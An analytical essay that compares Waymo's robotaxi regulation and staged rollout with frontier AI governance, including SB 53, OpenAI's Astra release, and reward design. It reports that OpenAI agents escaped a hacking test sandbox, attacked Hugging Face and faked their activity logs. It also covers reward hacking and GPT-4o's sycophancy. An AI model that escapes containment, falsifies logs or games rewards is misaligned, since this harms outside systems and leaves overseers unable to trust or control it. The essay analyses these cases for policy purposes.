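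Four states are too few to settle the question, and they differ in more than their laws. Phoenix has wide roads and dry weather, while California has Waymo's headquarters and two very large markets. Waymo's growth within Arizona is better evidence, because the state's rules stayed much the same after 2018. In January 2023, more than two years after opening in Phoenix, Waymo had driven only a million driverless miles in all its cities combined. At least 98% of its Phoenix miles came after that date, so the state's rules can't explain why Waymo drove so few miles before it and so many afterwards.

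Freeways are another good test, because Arizona didn't keep Waymo off them, yet the company waited five years after opening in Phoenix before it took the public onto one. It then started freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco at the same time, even though Arizona's rules are lenient and California's are strict.

Uber tested its cars under Arizona's lenient rules too, and it chose to take bigger risks.

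In some places the law keeps Waymo out. NetChoice, a technology industry lobby group that opposes such rules, says in *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn’t Human* that Kentucky, New York and Washington, D.C., still require a driver in self-driving taxis. Mowshowitz wrote that Waymo would be ready for Washington in 2026 if the city let it in. So regulation has had more effect on where Waymo operates than on how quickly it proceeded in the places that accepted it.

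### Other reasons for caution

For years Waymo's cars weren't good enough for the company to expand quickly. More recently it has also been short of cars. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that, except where there were legal barriers, growth depended mainly on getting enough of them. Waymo's figures for 2026 support him. About 3,900 vehicles were giving 500,000 rides a week, or about 18 a day each, which leaves little room to grow without a larger fleet.

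Liability and reputation also give Waymo reasons to be cautious. Mowshowitz defended its caution during the San Francisco power cut, arguing that a single incident could derail the programme. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, made a similar point about the company's withdrawal from freeways in November 2026. He thinks Waymo knows that losing its reputation for safety would threaten its expansion (Lansing 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*). Waymo plans to enter London and Japan next year.

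Waymo mostly chose its own pace, but it knew that regulators could shut it down, as California did with Cruise. That threat gives a company good reason to be careful even when no rule requires it to slow down. AI developers who face no comparable threat might choose differently, so Waymo's restraint is weak evidence of what they would do.

### Slowing release and forcing disclosure

A regulator can make a company wait and can make it report what goes wrong. Suppose one state delays a robotaxi service by two years but never asks for crash reports. It prevents some crashes during the delay but learns almost nothing. Another state lets the service start immediately but requires a report of every crash. It learns quickly, though its residents bear more of the risk. Iterative deployment can work without the delay if failures are mild, but outsiders need the reports to tell whether it is working.

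NHTSA has required reports since June 2021. Its standing order originally gave companies a day to report a serious crash involving an automated car, with less serious ones due monthly. In June 2025 the agency extended the deadline for serious crashes to five days and dropped the monthly reports for crashes with very little damage. (NetChoice still gives the deadline as 24 hours.)

Waymo began offering driverless rides in Phoenix before NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes. The company published some of its Arizona crash data in October 2020, but it could choose what to include. The IIHS researchers who later checked Waymo's record relied on the reports that NHTSA required.

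A disclosure rule can have more force when the state can withdraw a company's permit. Losing the right to operate in California hurt Cruise far more than the penalty for its false report. A state that doesn't require permits has to rely on fines, lawsuits or the company's concern for its reputation.

### Reporting rules for frontier AI

The main laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, don't require anything like a robotaxi permit. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before releasing the model, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains, but nobody has to approve the report.

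| Law | In force | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the EU's voluntary code |

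The EU's powers come closest to the DMV's. A developer doesn't need a licence to release a general-purpose model, but the European Commission can restrict the model or order it off the market afterwards.

California's lawmakers wanted SB 53 to produce evidence that could improve later rules, so the law makes companies disclose what they know. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the dilemma the lawmakers faced. A government may entrench bad rules if it acts too early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

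It failed to do this in its first big test. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of an internal hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from launching cyberattacks to measure how well they could hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

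OpenAI didn't have to report any of this to California. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The public learned the details because OpenAI disclosed them and let outside researchers investigate. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked, and could study only 18 days of activity.

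An earlier version of the bill might have required a report of the attack. In a 2025 press release, the bill's author listed major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model among the incidents that companies would have to report. Legislators then narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, companies must report loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

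SB 53 covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt, but not during a test designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. About two weeks after the state official spoke, the researchers published their finding that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. One could argue that this made the incident reportable, provided it also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

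Most of the faults that led Waymo to recall its cars, such as driving into closed freeway lanes, hurt nobody. Waymo still had to report them to NHTSA, because federal law requires companies to report a safety defect even if it hasn't injured anyone. Under a rule like California's, NHTSA would not have heard about those faults.

The public would also see less. NHTSA publishes crash reports, although companies can redact parts of them. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law and plans only an anonymized annual summary. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the attack, but it can also keep other developers from learning about weaknesses they need to fix.

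Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing of the committee she chairs that nobody could be sure whether any company was complying with SB 53. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

California has since added to its rules. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law under which the state will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which speeds up that work. MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances `Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that companies could also be required to have an emergency shutoff. Connecticut and Virginia already had verification laws. While Newsom was finishing the year's bills, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according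 to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### OpenAI's dispute with California

On 16 November 2026, five days after California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards.

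Much of the dispute is about disclosure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

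OpenAI says that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major AI lab has found (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is partly justified. Bonta uses the company's own admission of 80 incidents against it, and a lab that had looked less carefully would have had fewer to admit. If lawsuits fall mainly on companies that find their own failures, others may stop looking. Requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident would reduce that problem.

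Lansing contrasts Waymo, which cooperated with California, with OpenAI, which the state is taking to court. The facts are broadly right, but they are better evidence of the regulators' powers than of the companies' characters. The DMV could order Waymo off California's freeways with immediate effect, so Waymo had no choice there, although it did choose to stop freeway service elsewhere. When authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, it refused.

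Bonta had no permit to suspend. He is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and is asking a court to order changes and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of the two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. It could also count misleading statements to customers separately, which could make the total much larger.

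But in August, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company can sincerely want stricter rules for its whole industry and still withhold documents from an investigator.

A licence to release AI models wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack, because it happened during internal testing. California requires a permit to test a self-driving car on public roads, even with a safety driver at the wheel. OpenAI needed no equivalent permit to test models that could hack, and its internal test still reached another company's computers.

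## Whether staged expansion of driving areas is a model for releasing AI capabilities

Where regulators let Waymo operate, the company mostly decides for itself when its cars are ready for a new city, a new kind of road or worse weather. AI developers make similar decisions about who may use a model and what it may do. Waymo has described its procedure in unusual detail, so it is possible to check which parts would work for AI.

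### How Waymo opens a new area

When Waymo enters a new place, people first drive the cars by hand, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020). The software then drives with a trained operator at the wheel, and Waymo removes the operator only after a review. The software has a detailed map, so the car can devote its computing power to whatever is new, such as a detour. Engineers also stage situations on closed courses, partly to check that their simulator reproduces them correctly.

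In each city, Waymo compares its cars' driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software if necessary. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) reports that the company finds fewer of these peculiarities with each new city.

Waymo gives its first driverless rides to employees, then to people on an interest list, and then to everyone. In Dallas, nearly 150,000 people from the list rode between February and August 2026 before Waymo opened the service to all. Waymo treated freeways there as a separate stage, and driverless testing was the last step before it carried passengers on them. Waymo also goes back a stage when it introduces a new vehicle. When it began using the Hyundai Ioniq 5 in July, it put a specialist in the car, although the same generation of its driving system was already in use elsewhere.

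The software enforces the boundary by refusing any trip that starts, ends or passes outside the service area.

Waymo now says that nothing can substitute for miles driven without a human driver in the car, but it had few of them when it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. By September 2020, only 74,000 of its more than 20 million self-driving miles were driverless, or less than 0.4%. A company has to first decide to remove the driver without the best kind of evidence, which is a good reason to start with a small area and few cars.

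### The twelve criteria and who can refuse

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company applies the same review to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the review's twelve criteria.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
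|---|---|
| System safety | Faulty parts, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the service, and the likely harm |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Responses to dangers that other road users cause, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
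| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
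| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring after release, including decisions to suspend service |

Each method has an owner who reports how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders then drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board, made up of executives from safety, engineering and product, approves or refuses the release. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins.

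The board can approve less than the engineers want. It can leave dense fog out of the operational design domain, send the software to part of the fleet first, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow more miles in one city than another. Failing one criterion doesn't automatically block a release, although single events have blocked some deployments and restricted others.

Favarò and colleagues don't give the numerical targets, and Waymo combines the twelve results by judgement rather than a formula, so outsiders can't tell how close a release came to failing. Everyone who can refuse a release works for Waymo, as does the separate team that writes the safety case, the documented argument that the process works. California provides an outside check on some changes. For example, Waymo had to ask the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve adding a new vehicle, the Ojai, to its paid driverless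 service.

Other companies haven't settled these questions either. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated driving, found no generally effective way of deciding when a system is safe enough.

The review can also miss problems. Waymo had checked for improper stops and stranded cars, yet its fleet later stalled across San Francisco in the power cut. Waymo also approved the update that made its cars drive past school buses.

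### What a record in one city is worth in another

An insurer may have to price coverage for Waymo's cars in a city where they have never driven. Jang treats this as domain shift, meaning that a system will face different conditions from those in which it built its record.

The standard method gives a city's own record a weight Z = w/(w + K), where w is the amount of experience there, and gives the rest of the weight to the average across cities. K is large when the records are noisy and the cities differ little. In Phoenix, Waymo had 2.90 reportable crashes per million miles, most of which hurt nobody, and Z was 0.455. The four-city average was 5.59, so the insurer's estimate for Phoenix is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59, or about 4.37. In a city with no record, Z is zero and the estimate is the average across cities.

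That average can be a poor guide to the rate in any one city. Jang estimated Waymo's rate in San Francisco at 6.98, more than twice its rate in Phoenix. The true gap is probably smaller, because Jang split recent miles between cities by their shares of Waymo's all-time total, which undercounts miles in the cities where the service was growing fastest.

Jang therefore tried giving more weight to similar cities. He used a machine-learning model to compare 5,239 small areas in seven cities by their roads, population, land use and past crashes. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, Boston scored 0.87 against San Francisco, while Denver scored 0.76 against Austin and 0.74 against Phoenix.

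The predictions for new cities were still very uncertain. The 95% range for Denver ran from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles, and Miami's ran from 0.05 to 11.3. The predicted rates also look too low, since even Denver's upper limit is below the average for the four cities Jang studied. The formula for a new city apparently leaves out the effect of the software version, which Jang estimates to be large. The predictions are more useful for showing which cities' crash rates are most uncertain than for setting a price.

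Jang also tested the method by predicting each of the four cities from the other three. Predictions were very poor when the method assumed the same crash rate everywhere, and much better when it allowed cities to differ. Measuring how similar the cities were added no detectable improvement. Jang's simulations suggest that showing a benefit from measuring similarity, if there is one, would take about twelve cities. Waymo operates in more than twelve, but its safety analysis gives mileage for only five.

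As Waymo has expanded to new cities, its advantage over human drivers has stayed more consistent than its crash rate, presumably because streets that are hard for Waymo are often hard for people too. In Atlanta, which Waymo added to its safety analysis in June, the reduction in injury crashes is close to the overall figure.

AI developers can't count on a similar pattern, because a model may do well at tasks people find difficult and fail at ones they find easy. Jang raises a version of this problem for cars, since a similarity measure based on human crashes could miss failures peculiar to driverless cars, such as those in construction zones.

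### Astra, from pause to release

OpenAI was already releasing some models in stages before Astra. Neowin reports that the company offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to people defending critical infrastructure, and gave verified developers extra access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a few companies.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI uses capability thresholds to decide when a model needs more protection. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the "Critical" level could open up new ones. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends those safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique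 of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical model.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would monitor every use of Astra as an agent and work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

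OpenAI was already dealing with the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had played no part. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 18 August, its largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold.

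The public stages went faster. On 1 September, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities first, with a programme for defenders to follow. Two days later, it released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. Axios reported that a limited set of organisations got access first and that OpenAI promised Astra to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "in the coming days". TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that some users were annoyed by the wait and that Altman apologised.

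On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety documentation (OpenAI, 2026). In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, 2026).

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after suspecting that it was at the Critical level. The company was willing to stop work and accept delays, and it withheld the most dangerous uses. But it announced the wider release on the same day as the limited one, so it can't have based its plan for the second stage on the results of the first. In Nashville, by comparison, Waymo carried people from its interest list for about two months before opening to everyone, although it may have been waiting for cars as much as for evidence.

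### Where the comparison fails

Waymo can draw its service area on a map, but OpenAI can't list everything people will ask Astra to do. Even when OpenAI knows the request, it may not know the purpose. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw in software may want to repair it or exploit it, and the wording can be the same. Trusted access avoids this problem by checking the person instead of the request, but it works only as well as the identity checks and the person's own security.

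Limits on an AI agent's tools and permissions are closer to Waymo's limits on where its cars can drive. A developer can stop an agent from using the internet, spending more than $50 or changing files outside one folder, and ordinary software can enforce those limits whatever the user asks for. But OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July, whereas a Waymo never tries to leave its service area. OpenAI has since arranged its research networks so that an agent should have to break through more than one barrier to reach the internet.

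Waymo's geographic boundary isn't perfect either. A flood or a row of cones can put a street outside the operational design domain while it is still inside the service area, and the car must then recognise the change itself. Several Waymo recalls involved cars that failed to do so.

A new AI model may also differ from the last one more than Tampa differs from Phoenix. Waymo enters a city with a driving system that has already covered millions of miles elsewhere, whereas a developer that replaces an AI model changes the system everywhere it is used at once. Waymo's software updates also change the driving system in every city at once, and in Jang's model crash rates vary more between software versions than between cities. That finding is weak, because one version accounts for about 99% of the crash records and may have driven most of the miles.

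Staged release also ends once a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can then train the safeguards away. OpenAI says developers thinking of sharing weights should consider how a malicious person could modify the model. Developers would therefore need to test what the model can do after such changes, and complete any staged release on their own servers before publishing the weights.

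### What AI developers could copy

Waymo's practice of setting targets before each review is probably the most useful one to copy. Capability thresholds cover part of this, since they indicate when a model needs more protection. A developer could also state what evidence it would need before giving the model to more people.

Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that an agent causes a serious incident in fewer than one in 100,000 sessions. By the formula used earlier for traffic deaths, the developer would need about 300,000 sessions without a serious incident. With 2,000 trusted testers running five sessions a day each, that would take 30 days. The result would hold only if the developer's monitoring caught every serious incident, and only for people who use the agent much as the testers did. If the testers were security professionals, for example, a clean record might be little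 evidence of how the agent would behave with teenagers.

A limit on agent sessions would reduce the harm from a fault nobody has found yet, as Waymo's mileage cap does. A developer could also give a new model only the permissions its predecessor had, then add others one at a time. If something then went wrong, it would be easier to tell whether the model or the new permission caused the problem.

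Independent checks would be more useful if the reviewer could refuse a release. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised outside testing of Astra but didn't offer the testers a veto. Even without giving reviewers a veto, a developer could have a separate team write the safety case, as Waymo does, which Favarò and colleagues say reduces confirmation bias.

Waymo's on-call engineers can restrict all or part of the fleet at any hour. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for its research. If its monitors raise a top-priority alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

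The same habit could apply to public products. If an agent started sending emails its users hadn't approved, the developer could turn off sending for everyone and let the agent keep drafting. Businesses that relied on sending would suffer, so it would help to warn them in advance that it could be turned off. The developer would also need a test for turning it back on, because a fault can return after a repair, as Waymo found on freeways.

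## Whether robotaxi safety is a problem of competence or of alignment

A common objection to comparing Waymo with other AI developers is that a developer could copy Waymo's whole release procedure and still learn only how to make a system more reliable. A robotaxi that hits a pole has failed to perceive the pole or to predict what would happen, but it hasn't pursued a goal that its makers reject. So even a perfect record of removing such errors would not be evidence that the same method can remove a wrong goal.

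In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish accidents from misalignment. A misaligned system works as its designers specified, but the specification doesn't match what the designers or users intended.

One way to distinguish a failure of competence from a failure of alignment is to ask whether it would disappear if the car could see, predict and steer much better but had the same objective. If so, it was a failure of competence, whereas if the car would do the same thing more skilfully, it was a failure of alignment.

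The changes engineers made to fix a fault are a rough substitute for that experiment, which nobody can run directly. A fix that improved perception or prediction suggests the fault was one of competence, while a fix that changed the system's priorities suggests it was one of alignment.

### The test applied to Waymo's failures

The collisions with the towed pickup were failures of competence. Waymo's software mispredicted where the pickup would go, and a car that predicted correctly would have avoided it without any change in its priorities.

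The utility pole is slightly harder to classify. Waymo told NHTSA that the car's perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", and the update corrected this error, according to The Robot Report. Better perception would have raised the score if it was the car's own estimate of how bad a collision would be, but not if engineers had assigned low scores to a whole class of objects. Waymo attributes the score to the perception system, which favours treating the crash as a problem of competence.

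The school bus failures were problems of both competence and alignment. Waymo's cars drove on because their software wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus, so better prediction would probably have prevented most of the incidents. But under the old priorities, even a car with perfect prediction might have driven on if it really had been blocking a bus while children were crossing. Waymo's repair covered this case too, since the company said in its filing with NHTSA that the new software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying still for a bus with flashing lights.

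Waymo told NHTSA that its June repair for freeway construction zones also improved recognition of the zones and gave them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards. In the flooded-road case, the car detected the water and slowed down. It may have underestimated the danger or given it too little weight, but the filing doesn't make clear which.

The police traffic break is an even harder case. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* dates the encounter to 6 November, a few days earlier than Rivers' account implies. The California Highway Patrol was holding traffic behind its cars while officers cleared debris from Interstate 280. The Waymo edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved into the gap to block the Waymo.

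Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the police out of common sense. If the Waymo lacked that common sense, a more capable car would have inferred what the officers wanted. But a car could infer this and still give it no weight in its decisions. If its objective rewards progress and penalises only collisions and breaches of written rules, a more capable car might have reached the gap before the officer did. If the objective also penalises disobeying the police, a more capable car would have stayed back. Outsiders can't tell whether the failure was one of competence or alignment without knowing which objective is closer to Waymo's.

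### How assertively a car should drive

In 2025, people in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's cars had become pushier. The cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, which many human drivers do although it is technically against the rules (SFist, *It's Not Your Imagination*, 2025). Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said the company needed "confidently assertive" cars to expand in such a busy city, because passive cars disrupt traffic (quoted by Human Progress).

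Better perception can't settle how assertive a car should be. Suppose waiting for each pedestrian to reach the kerb takes an extra two seconds, and this happens ten times per ride. At 500,000 rides a week, the delay comes to about 2,800 hours. Even a car with perfect perception would need some way to weigh those hours against pedestrians' unease.

The public doesn't agree on the answer either. One resident told The Wall Street Journal about a Waymo that reportedly slowed at an intersection without fully stopping (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). She felt conflicted, because she also didn't want to sit behind a Waymo making a complete stop in a quiet neighbourhood with nobody around.

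Waymo wanted more assertive cars, so their assertiveness isn't misalignment with the company's aims. But Waymo also said it had not set out to make the cars bend traffic rules, as the Journal's reporter explained in an interview carried by the radio station KRWG (2025). Futurism lists illegal U-turns and running red lights among the behaviours people had observed. If the push for assertiveness caused these violations, they are a small case of misalignment, because Waymo didn't intend them. If the cars misread the signs or the lights, the problem is competence.

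### How engineers specify good driving

Many researchers train driving software by reinforcement learning. They write a reward function, which gives the software a number after each step of a drive, and the software learns to maximize the total. They have to combine progress, collisions, traffic law, passenger comfort and the effects on other people into that one number.

Small mistakes in how a designer assigns points can have bad results. Suppose the designer awards one point per kilometre and deducts three for a crash. A car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip scores 5 − 3 = 2, while a car that stays parked scores 0, so the software will learn that crashing is better than not going.

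Knox, Allievi and colleagues found that this mistake was common in published research (*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, 2021). They reviewed 19 papers and could make the comparison for nine reward functions, seven of which ranked the crash above staying parked.

They also calculated the crash risk below which each reward function favors driving over staying parked. Let a completed trip be worth 1, staying parked 0 and a crash −C. If the chance of a crash on each trip is q, the average score for driving is (1 − q) − qC, which is above zero whenever q is less than 1/(1 + C). With a penalty of 9, driving scores higher than staying parked even if the software crashes on almost one trip in ten. For driving to score higher only when there is less than one crash in 100,000 trips, the penalty must be about 100,000.

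By this measure, none of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimated for such a driver. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

A designer can't always fix this by setting an enormous penalty from the start, because software that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

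Designers also reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane. At least 13 of the 19 papers did something like this. A penalty for changing lanes may produce smooth driving on most trips, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In other fields, software has scored well in much stranger ways. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a program for a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race.

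Knox and colleagues saw no such catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers had caught them by trial and error. In all eight cases where researchers explained how they had chosen their rewards, they had run the software, watched it drive and adjusted the rewards until they were satisfied. This process corrects an objective iteratively, and it evidently works to some extent. But the adjusted objective may suit only the situations in which the designers tested it.

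These papers describe research systems, not Waymo's cars. But any company that builds driving software has to make similar choices, even if it doesn't use reinforcement learning. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the same criticisms to the objectives of systems built from separate modules.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes using reinforcement learning, in which the software practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. When the Critic flags poor driving on real roads, the company also generates better alternatives, trains the software on them and checks the result in simulation before release. Waymo doesn't disclose how it weighs a minute's delay against a small risk of a crash.

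This process can correct a wrong objective as well as a lack of skill, provided the Critic detects the bad behaviour. But Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying AI model. If that model misinterprets traffic breaks, the car may drive through one and the Critic may fail to flag it. Waymo acknowledges a version of this risk when it warns that the driving software could end up "grading its own homework" without a discerning Critic.

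### Checking each trajectory

Waymo supplements training with an onboard validation layer that can block a path the driving software proposes. If the software proposes moving into a gap in the next lane, the validation layer checks whether the car can physically make the move, whether the path would bring it too close to another vehicle, and whether traffic law allows it. Checking these things is a much narrower problem than driving well, which also includes choosing the best way to the destination, so a system can check a path that it could not have planned.

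The check requires explicit input, so Waymo's main model produces a description of objects and road layout as well as its internal representations. A network that turned camera images directly into steering commands would not produce that description.

However, the layer is itself partly an AI system. Waymo says the same perception models supply both the proposed path and signals for validating it, so if they miss a traffic cone, the check may miss it too. Waymo's cars also illegally passed school buses in the autumn of 2025, despite whatever checks they had at the time.

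Developers can build similar checks for some AI outputs. For instance, ordinary software can block a payment above a fixed sum, and formal verification can establish whether an AI-written program meets its specification. In both cases, someone has stated in advance what is acceptable.

A collision is bad whatever the passenger's reason for travelling, but the harm from many other AI outputs depends on the user's purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email, which could be marketing or part of a scam. A validation layer that read only the email would have no basis for blocking it.

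A developer could have a second AI model judge the first one's output, which is one of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor list. But the second model also needs a standard, and if it learned that standard from human approval, it may overlook the same faults people do. The problem is worst where the work is new. For example, if a model proposes a method for training its successor, experts may not know whether the method is safe until they have tried it.

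Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences outside the model, such as filters that catch a scam email when it arrives. Like Waymo's layer, a filter can stop a harmful action even if nobody knows what the system was aiming at. But someone must first anticipate that type of harm and build a filter for it.

### A small alignment problem, or none that matters

One reasonable conclusion is that driving contains a small alignment problem, on which Waymo has made some progress. The company had to specify how its cars should rank several things that people want, and it got parts of the ranking wrong. Engineers changed the priorities after use on public roads exposed the errors.

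Waymo can also measure success independently of its reward function. If a new set of priorities leads to more crashes or traffic citations per mile, the company can find out, however well the cars score in training. AI developers can sometimes do the same, for instance by checking whether a coding agent has deleted tests. It is much harder to find such a measure for a model that gives people advice about their lives.

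The opposite view is that driving poses no important alignment problem, because the car has no reason to mislead its makers. Its training rewards good driving, and it has no evident way to earn more reward by misleading engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider reinforcement learning on one objective over a long period especially likely to produce misalignment, but a taxi ride usually lasts minutes. When Waymo's cars had the wrong priorities about school buses, they drove past the buses in full view of the cameras and did nothing to stop Waymo from changing those priorities. On this view, correcting a thousand visible errors in a car's priorities would not show that anyone could correct a system with a reason to hide them.

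Both conclusions are defensible because they concern different failures. Waymo's record is modest evidence that a company can correct a badly specified objective when the resulting behaviour is visible. The evidence is only modest because Waymo changed its cars' priorities around construction zones in June, and the cars were entering closed lanes again by October. The record provides almost no evidence about AI systems that conceal their aims.

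A wrong objective can also escape notice without any deception. Waymo's rule about not blocking priority vehicles was in the software before August 2025, but it didn't cause this behaviour until an update to a different part of the system exposed the problem, which nobody had hidden. An AI developer who could prove that a model was honest would still have to look for faults like that one.

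## Whether failures of AI models are visible, recoverable and non-strategic

OpenAI has at least twice noticed an AI model misbehaving and corrected it, much as Waymo corrected its cars' priorities around school buses. But in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, discovered that their models had accessed computer systems without permission, in some cases months earlier.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

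On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering people and also confirming their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday, and staff watched the early results over the weekend. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

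The fault came from training. OpenAI uses several signals to reward a model for good answers, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is close to what Wentworth feared from training on human approval. It also resembles Waymo's school bus fault, which appeared when a new prediction method interacted with an old rule.

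OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

The trial with a small group was a staged release, but it failed to reveal the model's sycophancy because OpenAI judged the results largely by whether users were pleased. A sycophantic model is good at pleasing users, so a larger trial might well have failed in the same way.

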